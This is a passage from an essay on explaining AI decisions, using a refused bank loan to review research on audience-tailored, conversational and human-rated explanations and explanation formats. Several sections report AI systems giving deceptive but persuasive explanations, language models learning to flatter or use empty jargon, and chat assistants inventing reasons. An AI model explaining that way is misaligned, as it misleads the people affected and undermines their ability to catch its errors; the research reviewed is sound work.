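A bank can follow the same order, first establishing what the model used and then choosing which part to mention based on the recipient's interests. Job history cannot explain the refusal, even if the applicant suspects it does, because the model does not use it. The view therefore needs some way to establish what the model used, and so faces all the difficulties of testing faithfulness. If two analysts disagree about what the model used, as they easily could in Mahale's experiment, knowing who wants the explanation won't settle which of them is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar criticism of the original account,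 which offers little guidance when scientists accept a theory but disagree about whether it explains something.

Philosophers also disagree about what role the audience plays. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, but in a story by van Fraassen, someone built the tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow appears to explain the height. Critics answer that the builder's desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. On their account, people's interests determine which question they ask, but the facts determine the answer once the question is fully stated. This more modest claim is enough for the loan example, because every answer in the table stays correct no matter who reads it.

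### What the recipient already believes

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) include the recipient's beliefs in the definition of a good explanation. They start from the counterfactual explanation, but argue that the explainer must also consider how strongly the recipient already believes each fact the explanation could cite.

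The refusal shows why it could matter who is asking. A large enough change in either the $2,800 income in the bank's records or the $3,000 limit would have reversed it, so counterfactual dependence alone gives no reason to cite one over the other. But an applicant who knows their own income needs to hear about the limit, while a loan officer already knows the limit and needs to hear about the income. An applicant whose payslip shows $3,800 would be surprised by the figure in the bank's records.

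*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) had already linked counterfactuals to beliefs, also using the example of a bank loan. It points out that someone who expected to be refused would not need to ask why. But the paper also requires an explanation to reveal any prejudicial factor that affects the recipient, whatever the recipient expected, and even if something else would have produced the same result. Suppose a model refuses all women and also refuses anyone who earns less than $3,000. For a woman who earns $2,800, a search that changes one field at a time would find neither cause, because either is enough for a refusal. An explanation that covered only what she expected or thought to ask might also leave out the prejudice.

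Mahon and colleagues also use their definition to argue that language-model outputs are hard to explain well. One difficulty is that a language model's answer depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody outside the field has beliefs about them. An applicant, by contrast, has beliefs about income, debts and the other fields on a form, so an explainer can look for the one that will tell the applicant something new. The recipient of a language model's answer does understand some facts, such as the wording of the prompt, but these may affect the answer in ways that nobody has measured.

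*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates another difficulty using the example of a clinic deciding which patients to fast-track. A simple scoring model always adds 1.0 to a patient's score for elevated troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The clinic later adds a chat assistant. When Dana asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal, it replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. This gives Dana no definite effect to compare with her beliefs or check later. The paper asks whether a system has a stable structure that people can inspect, change and hold to account, and does not conclude that only simple models are explainable. It also warns that a chat assistant can hide such a structure in the model beneath it.

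### One definition or several kinds of explanation

Engineers need a definition of explanation that they can write into a system's requirements. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines earlier definitions to provide one. It defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter in a given context and for a given goal. This person represents a target group and has its typical background knowledge. For a smart coffee machine, the groups might be coffee drinkers, maintenance workers and software developers.

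The definition separates the context in which something happened from the context in which a system explains it. In one example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee, gives up, and later gets a message about the machine on his phone. Instructions that would have helped him at the machine may be useless by then. Leue and colleagues also propose adding correctness to the definition, which seems necessary because people can feel that a false explanation has helped them understand.

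Yao (2021) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that people use the word "explanation" for four different things, each with its own standard of success.

| Kind of explanation | What it does | An example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Exposes the model's inner mechanisms | Which part of the network responds to income |
| Explication | Makes an output understandable | Why the model refused this application |
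| Expectation | Gives a stable generalisation about the model | How the model treats loans of this size |
| Role | Justifies using the model in its social setting | Why the bank lets a model decide at all |

Yao distinguishes the kinds of explanation by what they let people change. A diagnostic explanation should identify something inside the model that an engineer can change, while a role explanation may lead the bank to stop using the model for some decisions. No kind can replace the others, just as an account of how electrons move through a processor cannot replace an account of what a program does.

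Mahon and colleagues adapt explanations to one person's beliefs, Leue and colleagues to the typical member of a group, and Yao to the change someone wants to make. Of the three proposals, Yao's seems the easiest to test, at least for diagnostic explanations, because an engineer can alter the part named in an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But a person's role does not determine which kind of explanation they need. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may want to know both why the application failed and why the bank relied on the model.

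### Evidence that people need different explanations

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had 698 people in the US rank six explanations of an AI system's output. Each person read about one of six situations, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a driving app that predicted a late arrival. One explanation listed all the causes. The others compared the person's case with a hypothetical one, with their own past, or with other people who got the same or the opposite result.

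Overall, people preferred the complete list, which fits poorly with the idea that they want short, contrastive explanations. For the loan, they liked it less than in the other situations, and favoured the counterfactual and the comparison with someone who had got a loan. For the late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual trips did about as well as the complete list.

These were preferences about written stories, and nobody in the study had to act on an explanation. Participants' comments also suggest that some of them preferred explanations that matched their own beliefs. In the loan scenario, they often picked explanations that mentioned income or employment because they were already sure that these mattered. A system trained to satisfy such preferences might cite income in every refusal, even when income had not affected the decision.

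Expectations also affect how much people want to know. Penn State's *To explain or not?* reports an experiment in which 227 single people used a fictitious dating site. The site said it normally gave each user five "Top Picks", then gave each person five, two or ten. People who got five trusted the system without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more after a simple explanation, and those who got two needed a more detailed one. A refused applicant is in a similar position to someone who got two, so a one-word reason such as "income" would probably not satisfy them. The experiment shows when people want an explanation, but the researchers had also made up the algorithm and they measured trust, so an invented reason might have satisfied people just as well.

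In *"That's (Not) the Output I Expected!"* (2021), Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill studied explanations of a text classifier. When the output matched people's expectations, they considered a plain account of the reasons appropriate. When it didn't, neither that account nor a counterfactual explanation seemed to be what they wanted. Any method that infers the right explanation from the recipient's expectations therefore fails when the output is surprising, which is when people most want an explanation.

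### Explaining as a conversation

If a system can't work out in advance what someone needs, it can ask. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues go further in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021). They criticise explainable AI for treating recipients as passive, and argue that explainer and recipient build an understanding together. The explainer monitors how well the recipient is following and adjusts its help, while the recipient gives cues that guide the explainer. If this is right, the target should be a way of conducting a conversation rather than a letter, even one tailored to its reader.

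At the bank, a program might begin by asking the applicant what they think went wrong. The applicant suspects their recent job change. The program replies that the model does not use job history and relied mainly on an income of $2,800, then asks whether that figure is right. The applicant checks a payslip and finds the clerk's mistake. Neither the bank nor the applicant could have fully explained the refusal alone, because the bank didn't know the figure was wrong and the applicant didn't know the model had relied on it.

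Henning Wachsmuth and Milad Alshomary (2022) built a corpus of 65 conversations from a video series by the magazine *Wired*, in which experts explain 13 topics to five kinds of listener, from a child to a fellow expert. Annotators labelled each of the 1,550 turns by topic, type of utterance (such as a question) and role in the explanation (such as testing what the listener already knows). Language models predicted these labels better when they took the sequence of turns into account, which fits the idea that each step in an explanation depends on the earlier ones. But *Wired* made the videos for a general audience, and the corpus doesn't measure how much the listeners learned.

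Controlled experiments have had mixed results. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li gave 120 people explanations of how models classify images. Half of the participants then discussed the explanations with a human expert, and the others read about them on their own. The conversations improved comprehension and trust, but reading did not. This is encouraging for conversational explanations, though the expert was human and understood the methods.

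*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People understood the system better and trusted it more with the conversational interface. But both groups relied too much on the system's advice, and over-reliance was worse when a language model powered the conversation. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the system better than they did.

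This matters more for a loan officer than for an applicant, because the officer can accept a wrong recommendation, while the applicant has already been turned down. But a pleasant conversation could also convince applicants that a mistaken refusal was fair. The course-planning example shows how this might happen. A language model that accepts whatever the applicant assumes will seem attentive while making up reasons.

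### Training and testing when the target varies

The main practical objection is that a system cannot be trained or tested against a target that changes with every recipient. A bank can compare a letter with a reference letter, but it can't compare it with a different ideal for each reader, because nobody has written those ideals down. Anyone could also easily excuse a bad explanation by saying it was meant for someone else.

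One reply is to score an explanation by what the recipient can do afterwards. The bank could count how many applicants with a wrong figure on file find the mistake, regardless of what they and the program say to each other. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) uses a test of this kind for language models' explanations of denied requests. A fixed rule makes each decision, so the researchers can check whether an explanation gives real recourse without comparing it with a reference answer. Of the explanations that gave real recourse, 23% were incomplete accounts of the decision. Conversely, a complete explanation gives no recourse if its reasons are facts the person can't change. Language models were also poor judges of whether an explanation was correct, but asking them about the outcome instead gave a useful signal.

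This reply works only once somebody has chosen the outcome. If the bank chose trust, the program might learn to flatter applicants. Testing conversations is also expensive, because the bank needs new people for every version of the program. Language models could play the applicants, but Hong and Roth's experiment suggests that they would be a poor guide to how people respond.

Another reply is to accept a set of explanations in place of a single answer. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, calls this a Rashomon explanation set. An explanation E belongs to the set if it meets both of these conditions:

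distance between E and the true explanation ≤ θ

prediction error with E ≤ lowest possible error + θ

Here θ is the tolerance, and the prediction error comes from a model that takes E as part of its input. In a test with simulated credit scores, GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 0.81 with the true formula, and 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, so an imperfect explanation can be useful.

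Li also proves that any explanation that is wrong about some group of cases can do well on average and badly after a change in the population:

extra error after the change ≥ λδ − ε

In this formula, λ is the extra weight on the group that the explanation gets wrong, δ is the explanation's average extra error on that group, and ε is the most by which its overall error could differ from the true model's before the change. Suppose the simple rule in a letter has an error rate 50 percentage points higher than the true model's on applications for small loans, but within 2 points of it overall. If the bank then puts 30% extra weight on such applications, the rule's overall error rate will be at least 0.3 × 50 − 2 = 13 points higher than the true model's. The bank therefore has good reason to test its explanations separately on different groups of recipients.

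The set leaves room to choose an explanation that suits the recipient, after checking that it is accurate. But Li combines the whole set into one explanation instead of choosing among its members for different people. Li uses "useful" to mean useful for prediction, and leaves usefulness as people perceive it to future work. "True" refers to the relationships in the data, which may differ from what a bank's model computed. Li's proof that the set has members assumes that a badly wrong explanation cannot lead to near-perfect predictions by accident. An explanation that cites income could lead to such predictions when the real factor is a closely correlated postcode. The method therefore shows that a target can allow for several answers, but not how to match them to recipients.

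The most workable reply is probably to set a target for each role and question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a feature may seem to depend on context only because part of it is unstated. "Why did the model refuse this application?" has many good answers, but "Which single change to this application would have led to approval?" has answers that anyone with the model can check. The bank could write down a few such questions for applicants, engineers and regulators, and train and test the system on each. A conversation would then be needed mainly to find out which question the person has.

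This gives up some of what Rohlfing and colleagues want, since people can have needs that no list covers. It also relies on people asking the right question. An applicant who has no idea that the model treats women differently will not ask about it, so the bank would have to tell her unprompted.

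## Whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one

A bank that wants to know whether its letters explain refusals well could ask the applicants who receive them. If people tend to give better explanations higher ratings, a target is much easier to find. The bank could have people rank several letters about each refusal and train a system to write the kind they prefer, much as developers already use human feedback to train chatbots. Otherwise, the same training would produce a system that pleases people without necessarily explaining decisions well.

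Researchers who want machines to explain as people do, or to suit each recipient, rely on recipients to recognise which explanations serve them. Jacovi and Goldberg deny that people can judge faithfulness at all. Other researchers score explanations by the reader's predictions or decisions, so they don't need the reader's opinion of the explanation.

### Empty reasons

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known evidence that people accept bad explanations. In a university library in New York, an experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a copying machine to let the experimenter go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person,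 and large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people tend to agree out of habit when a request comes with a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. If so, an applicant who badly needs a loan should be harder to satisfy with an empty reason than someone at a copying machine.

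The evidence for the habit is thin. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request, and one of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated the experiment with groups of 42 and 96 people and did not get the same result either time. In another of Folkes's studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to the reason. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted more than 1,500 citations of the original experiment and found recent papers that still repeat its result without question.

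A placebic explanation, or placebo explanation, has the form of an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested such explanations in a mock-up of a meal-planning app. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got real ones. Two of the people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in computing, so the study is only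 weak evidence that the effect carries over to machines.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test that also measured what people had learned. Their 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age after answering. A third of the participants also got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The last third got none. In ten further cases without any help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet people given empty explanations were as satisfied with the system as those given useful ones.

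Two other ratings in the study tracked performance more closely. People who said the practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had helped them understand, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.39 and −0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their errors and bonus payments case by case, so they may have been rating their own scores. Neither rating differed significantly between the useful and the empty explanations.

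People don't always fall for a bad explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In an image-classification experiment described in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If a model really does rely on strange patterns, a faithful explanation of it may also make little sense to people and get poor ratings.

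### Irrelevant neuroscience and jargon

An explanation can also seem better than it is because it sounds scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions of each added that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which does not help explain the finding. Good explanations got higher ratings overall, but mentioning brain scans raised the ratings of the bad ones among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It did not raise them among 48 experts.

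This effect has held up better than the copying machine effect. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, cite an analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants that found a mild but consistent effect on laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

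Their more troubling result concerns explanations in general. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones, which explained nothing, averaged 0.20. Even some experienced academics gave a bad explanation two or three points. Ratings also varied about as much with the psychological finding being explained as with whether the explanation was good or bad. So if the bank compared ratings of letters about different refusals, it might learn more about the refusals than about the letters. It would do better to compare different letters about the same refusal.

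Technical words have a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) worked out when and why in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Complete explanations described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the light that comes out.

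Without jargon, people gave circular explanations an average satisfaction rating of 2.8 and complete ones 4.4, so they could tell something was missing from the circular ones. Adding jargon raised the rating of circular explanations to about 3.5 but did not raise the rating of complete ones. Satisfaction fell when jargon replaced ordinary words in a complete explanation. People seem to assume that a term they don't know fills the gap they noticed. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised ratings, so the effect did not depend on learning anything from the terms.

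A circular explanation for refusing the loan might read "We refused your application because your risk-adjusted affordability index fell outside our acceptance region." This means only that the applicant did not qualify. If the lender wrote that plainly, most applicants would see that the letter gives no reason, and US law already forbids lenders to give such an answer. The technical version might satisfy more applicants. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that language models may learn to use jargon this way because it appeals to people.

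Being impressed by jargon can be reasonable, because someone who reads an unfamiliar term may suppose that an expert could explain it. Cruz and Lombrozo found in several experiments that jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. But the applicant has no expert to turn to except the bank, and a letter that makes them less likely to ask questions helps the bank more than the applicant.

### Preferred explanations and better decisions

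Ratings would still be useful if people preferred the explanations that helped them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. People judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanations either listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four plates it had classed as similar. The table gives the results for the 65 people who saw both kinds.

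| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this kind | 63% | 37% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred and trusted the lists, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. Someone who sees a picture of churros with chocolate beside four plates of sweet potato fries can tell right away what went wrong. People's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, since the AI was usually right. Choosing the wrong kind would therefore have mattered mainly when the AI made a mistake.

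Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 other people to predict the AI's answers instead of giving their own. This group predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, and most of them preferred the similar plates. A designer could not have worked out the results of the real task from their accuracy or their preferences. This is a problem for judging explanations by simulatability, because it suggests that even a measure of performance can mislead if people perform a different task from the one that matters. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people study an AI's explanations closely when they have to predict its answers, but often don't when they have a decision to make.

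People's preferences can mislead even more when an honest explanation contains bad news. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after misleading explanations as after truthful ones that revealed the bias. In Martens and colleagues' example, the dishonest letter to a woman would probably score well in a satisfaction survey for the same reason.

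### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write a reason for almost any answer, including a false one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each statement as true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

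A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People were randomly assigned to see explanations, so this is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled them. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

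Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This is weaker evidence, because they had not planned the comparison, and because honest explanations have less room to shift beliefs if people start out roughly right. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point.

One of the paper's trivia examples has its labels reversed. The explanation that a plane's black box is matte black is labelled honest, and the explanation that it is bright orange is labelled deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This may be a slip in preparing the examples, and the main results come from the headlines. But the researchers had checked the explanations themselves, so the error also shows how easily careful readers can miss a fluent false explanation.

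Length can mislead people even without any deception. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, they calculated

discrimination = P(a random correct answer gets a higher estimate than a random wrong one)

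Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgement scores 1. With the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies had about nine, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies. A bank that trained its system on applicants' confidence in its letters could therefore end up with longer letters that are no more informative.

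The participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. But people who need an explanation usually lack expertise, and more fluent models are unlikely to make errors easier to see.

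### What people do notice

The same experiments contain evidence that people's judgements of explanations have some value. In both neuroscience studies, readers preferred good explanations to bad ones, and they noticed when an explanation in plain words was circular. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when the conclusion did not follow from the reason given. People seem fairly good at noticing that a reason is missing or irrelevant, but much worse at noticing that it is false.

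Some preferences may even guide people towards the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity and success on new data among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo found in 2010 that people who had to explain why items belonged to different categories were more likely to discover a rule that covered every item. Looking for a broad explanation helped them learn. But in a 2013 study with Bob Rehder, Williams and Lombrozo found that explaining made people learn more slowly when the pattern had exceptions. An applicant who tries to find one rule behind their own refusal and a friend's approval might discover the $3,000 limit, or wrongly extend it to small loans.

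People don't consistently prefer simple explanations either. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes, or added a label that explained nothing. It also reports that the feeling of understanding often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate.

A better reason for optimism is that people's judgements improve when they have to use an explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo tested two ways to reduce the effect of jargon on ratings. In one experiment, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that required a detail found only in the complete explanations, and then rated it again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to about 0.55. In the other experiment, people explained the phenomenon themselves before rating the original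 explanation again, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Both methods seem to work by making people notice the gap that the jargon had hidden.

Trying to explain also helped people judge their own explanations. They predicted how good other people would find them, and 421 others rated a selection. The predictions were reliably related to the ratings only after people had tried to write an explanation. Most people who had read jargon left it out of their own explanations. Even so, jargon kept about half of its advantage in both experiments, so the bank could not rely on these remedies alone.

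### Opinions to collect and results to measure

Ratings are most useful for things that readers can observe directly, such as whether they understood a letter's wording, whether it offended them and whether they still have a question. The choice of question also matters. Cruz and Lombrozo found that replacing the plain words of a circular explanation with jargon made it more satisfying to people but less comprehensible. A bank would have kept the jargon if it had asked applicants only about satisfaction and not about comprehensibility.

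The bank could also let applicants choose between two letters explaining the same refusal, provided it had already checked both against the model. It could then use their preferences to decide the tone or the order of the facts with little risk. The bank would do better to ask applicants after they have tried to use the letters, for instance by explaining to someone else why they were refused.

The bank cannot learn from readers' opinions whether a letter helps them find errors, because a reader who misses an error doesn't know it. It could measure this by giving volunteers a mock application, a payslip and a letter, with a wrong income figure in some of the files, and counting how many found the mistake and how many complained about a correct figure. To find out whether a letter helps loan officers overrule the right refusals, it would have to test them on past decisions with known outcomes.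 Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that asking the officers to predict the model's decisions would not be enough. Neither ratings nor these tests would show whether a letter is faithful to the model, which takes experiments on the model itself.

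## How much an explanation should say, and in what form

Suppose the bank has checked every statement it might make about the refusal against its model. It still has to decide how many of these statements to send the applicant, and whether to present them as sentences, numbers or a chart. Researchers have tested both choices by measuring which explanations people liked, what they understood, or how well they performed a task, and which explanation does best often depends on the measure.

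### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness from completeness, which words like "simple" and "detailed" don't separate. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system it describes ("the whole truth"). The bank can give up either one to make its letter shorter or easier to read.

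| What the bank might write | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income of $2,800 a month is too low for a loan of $20,000 with your debts." | High | Low |
| "Our model looks at income, debts and loan amount. In practice, it accepts people who earn $3,000 or more and refuses everyone else." | Low | Medium |
| "Our model looks at income, debts and loan amount, and ignores job history. Your income counted heavily against you and your debts slightly. For $20,000 with debts like yours, it accepts incomes of $3,000 or more. On your present income, it would have accepted $18,000." | High | High |

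The second letter is unsound because the model accepts some people on lower incomes if they ask for less. But a letter can be sound and still dishonest, like the one Martens and colleagues describe, in which every statement was true.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the distinction with a music recommender. It chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with a collection of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The less sound explanations described a single tree, or a tree with only one test, as if it were the whole collection. The less complete ones showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out a flow chart of the whole process. The researchers scored each person's understanding from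 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements the person made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones.

The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people who got that version scored near the bottom. People who got the soundest and most complete version took three of the top four places. Those who got a sound but incomplete version had some of the worst scores, because they pored over the decision trees and neglected everything else. Readers found the complete but unsound version worth the effort but trusted it the least. One of them could not see why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

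Only four or five people saw each version, and they spent up to two hours with a researcher who asked about every song. Few applicants would study a refusal letter that closely, but they would probably make the same kind of mistake as the people in the study. Everyone there had a full list of the recommender's inputs, and everyone still assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. So a list of the fields the bank uses may not stop an applicant from blaming a job change. The bank would do better to say outright that job history made no difference.

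### New terms cost more than extra lines

Two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of effort to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this effort with short lists of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would change it. The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analysed the answers of 367.

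Newly defined terms slowed people down the most, by about 20 seconds in some cases. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same condition in several rules added a few seconds at most. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because people were told to put accuracy before speed.

People were faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when they defined it once and then referred to it by name. If this carries over to letters, the bank should avoid defining an "affordability ratio" in one paragraph and applying it in the next. It could mention the applicant's income and debts again instead.

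People also made more mistakes answering what-if questions than predicting a recommendation. An applicant who gets only the model's rules would have to work out what a smaller loan would have changed, which is a what-if question, so the bank should give the answer directly.

Lage and colleagues also asked people how easy each explanation was to use, and the ratings largely matched how long people took. This is weak evidence that people prefer short explanations in general, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner. A loan applicant may gladly spend another minute reading a letter about the loan.

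### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

A loan officer needs to notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that a full view of the model sometimes makes this harder. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a model that added up amounts for features such as floor area. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same prices for nearly all the apartments.

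People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to do so. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gave a price that was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

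The researchers suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some people read a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them. The four experiments, with 3,800 participants, show that displaying a model's formula can help people understand the model but make its errors harder to catch. A loan officer might likewise study the weights on a scorecard and miss that an applicant with an income of $2,800 has more debt than any bank would have lent on that income. A short warning about the odd combination would probably help more than the scorecard.

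People may still want the detail. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 participants short or detailed accounts of the data used to train an AI system. Participants preferred the detailed accounts, although these took more mental effort. After reading them, participants also rated the system as fairer and more trustworthy, and felt they understood it better. Anik and Bunt also tried progressive disclosure, which shows a little at first and more on request. It did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

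These results concern preferences and perceived understanding, so they do not contradict the apartment experiments. Detail about the training data may also be more useful than detail about a formula, because only the former could reveal that a bank's records wrongly list repaid loans as defaults.

### One refusal in five forms

Even a letter of fixed length can take several forms. The table shows five ways to explain the same refusal. The scores and past case are made up.

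| Form | The loan decision | What it expresses well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Income −30, debts −6, loan amount −1 | How much each field counted compared with the others | What change would reverse the decision |
| Rule | For $20,000 with debts like these, refuse incomes under $3,000 | How the model treats a whole group of applications | Why the bank set the limit there |
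| Similar past case | The model refused someone with an income of $2,750, similar debts and the same loan amount | Whether the model treats similar people alike | Which of the shared features mattered |
| Counterfactual | With an income of $3,000, the model would have accepted the application | A specific change that leads to approval | Other changes, and other factors that counted |
| Prose | "We refused your application because…" | Any of the above, with reasons and reservations | Nothing in principle, but nothing about the form keeps it accurate |

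Even a correct explanation, such as these scores, can mislead. An applicant who sees a score close to zero for the loan amount could easily conclude that asking for less would not help, although the model would have accepted $18,000. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent such misunderstandings. Here the bank could put the sentence about $18,000 next to the scores.

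From a past case, the applicant can see that someone similar was also refused, but not whether income or debts decided both cases. A second past case, in which someone with the same debts and a higher income got the loan, would suggest that income mattered. The bank would have to choose both cases carefully to avoid revealing another customer's finances.

Prose can combine the strengths of the other forms, and language models have made it easy to produce. Unlike a score, though, a fluent paragraph from a language model may not be based on a calculation that somebody can repeat.

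### Putting scores into words

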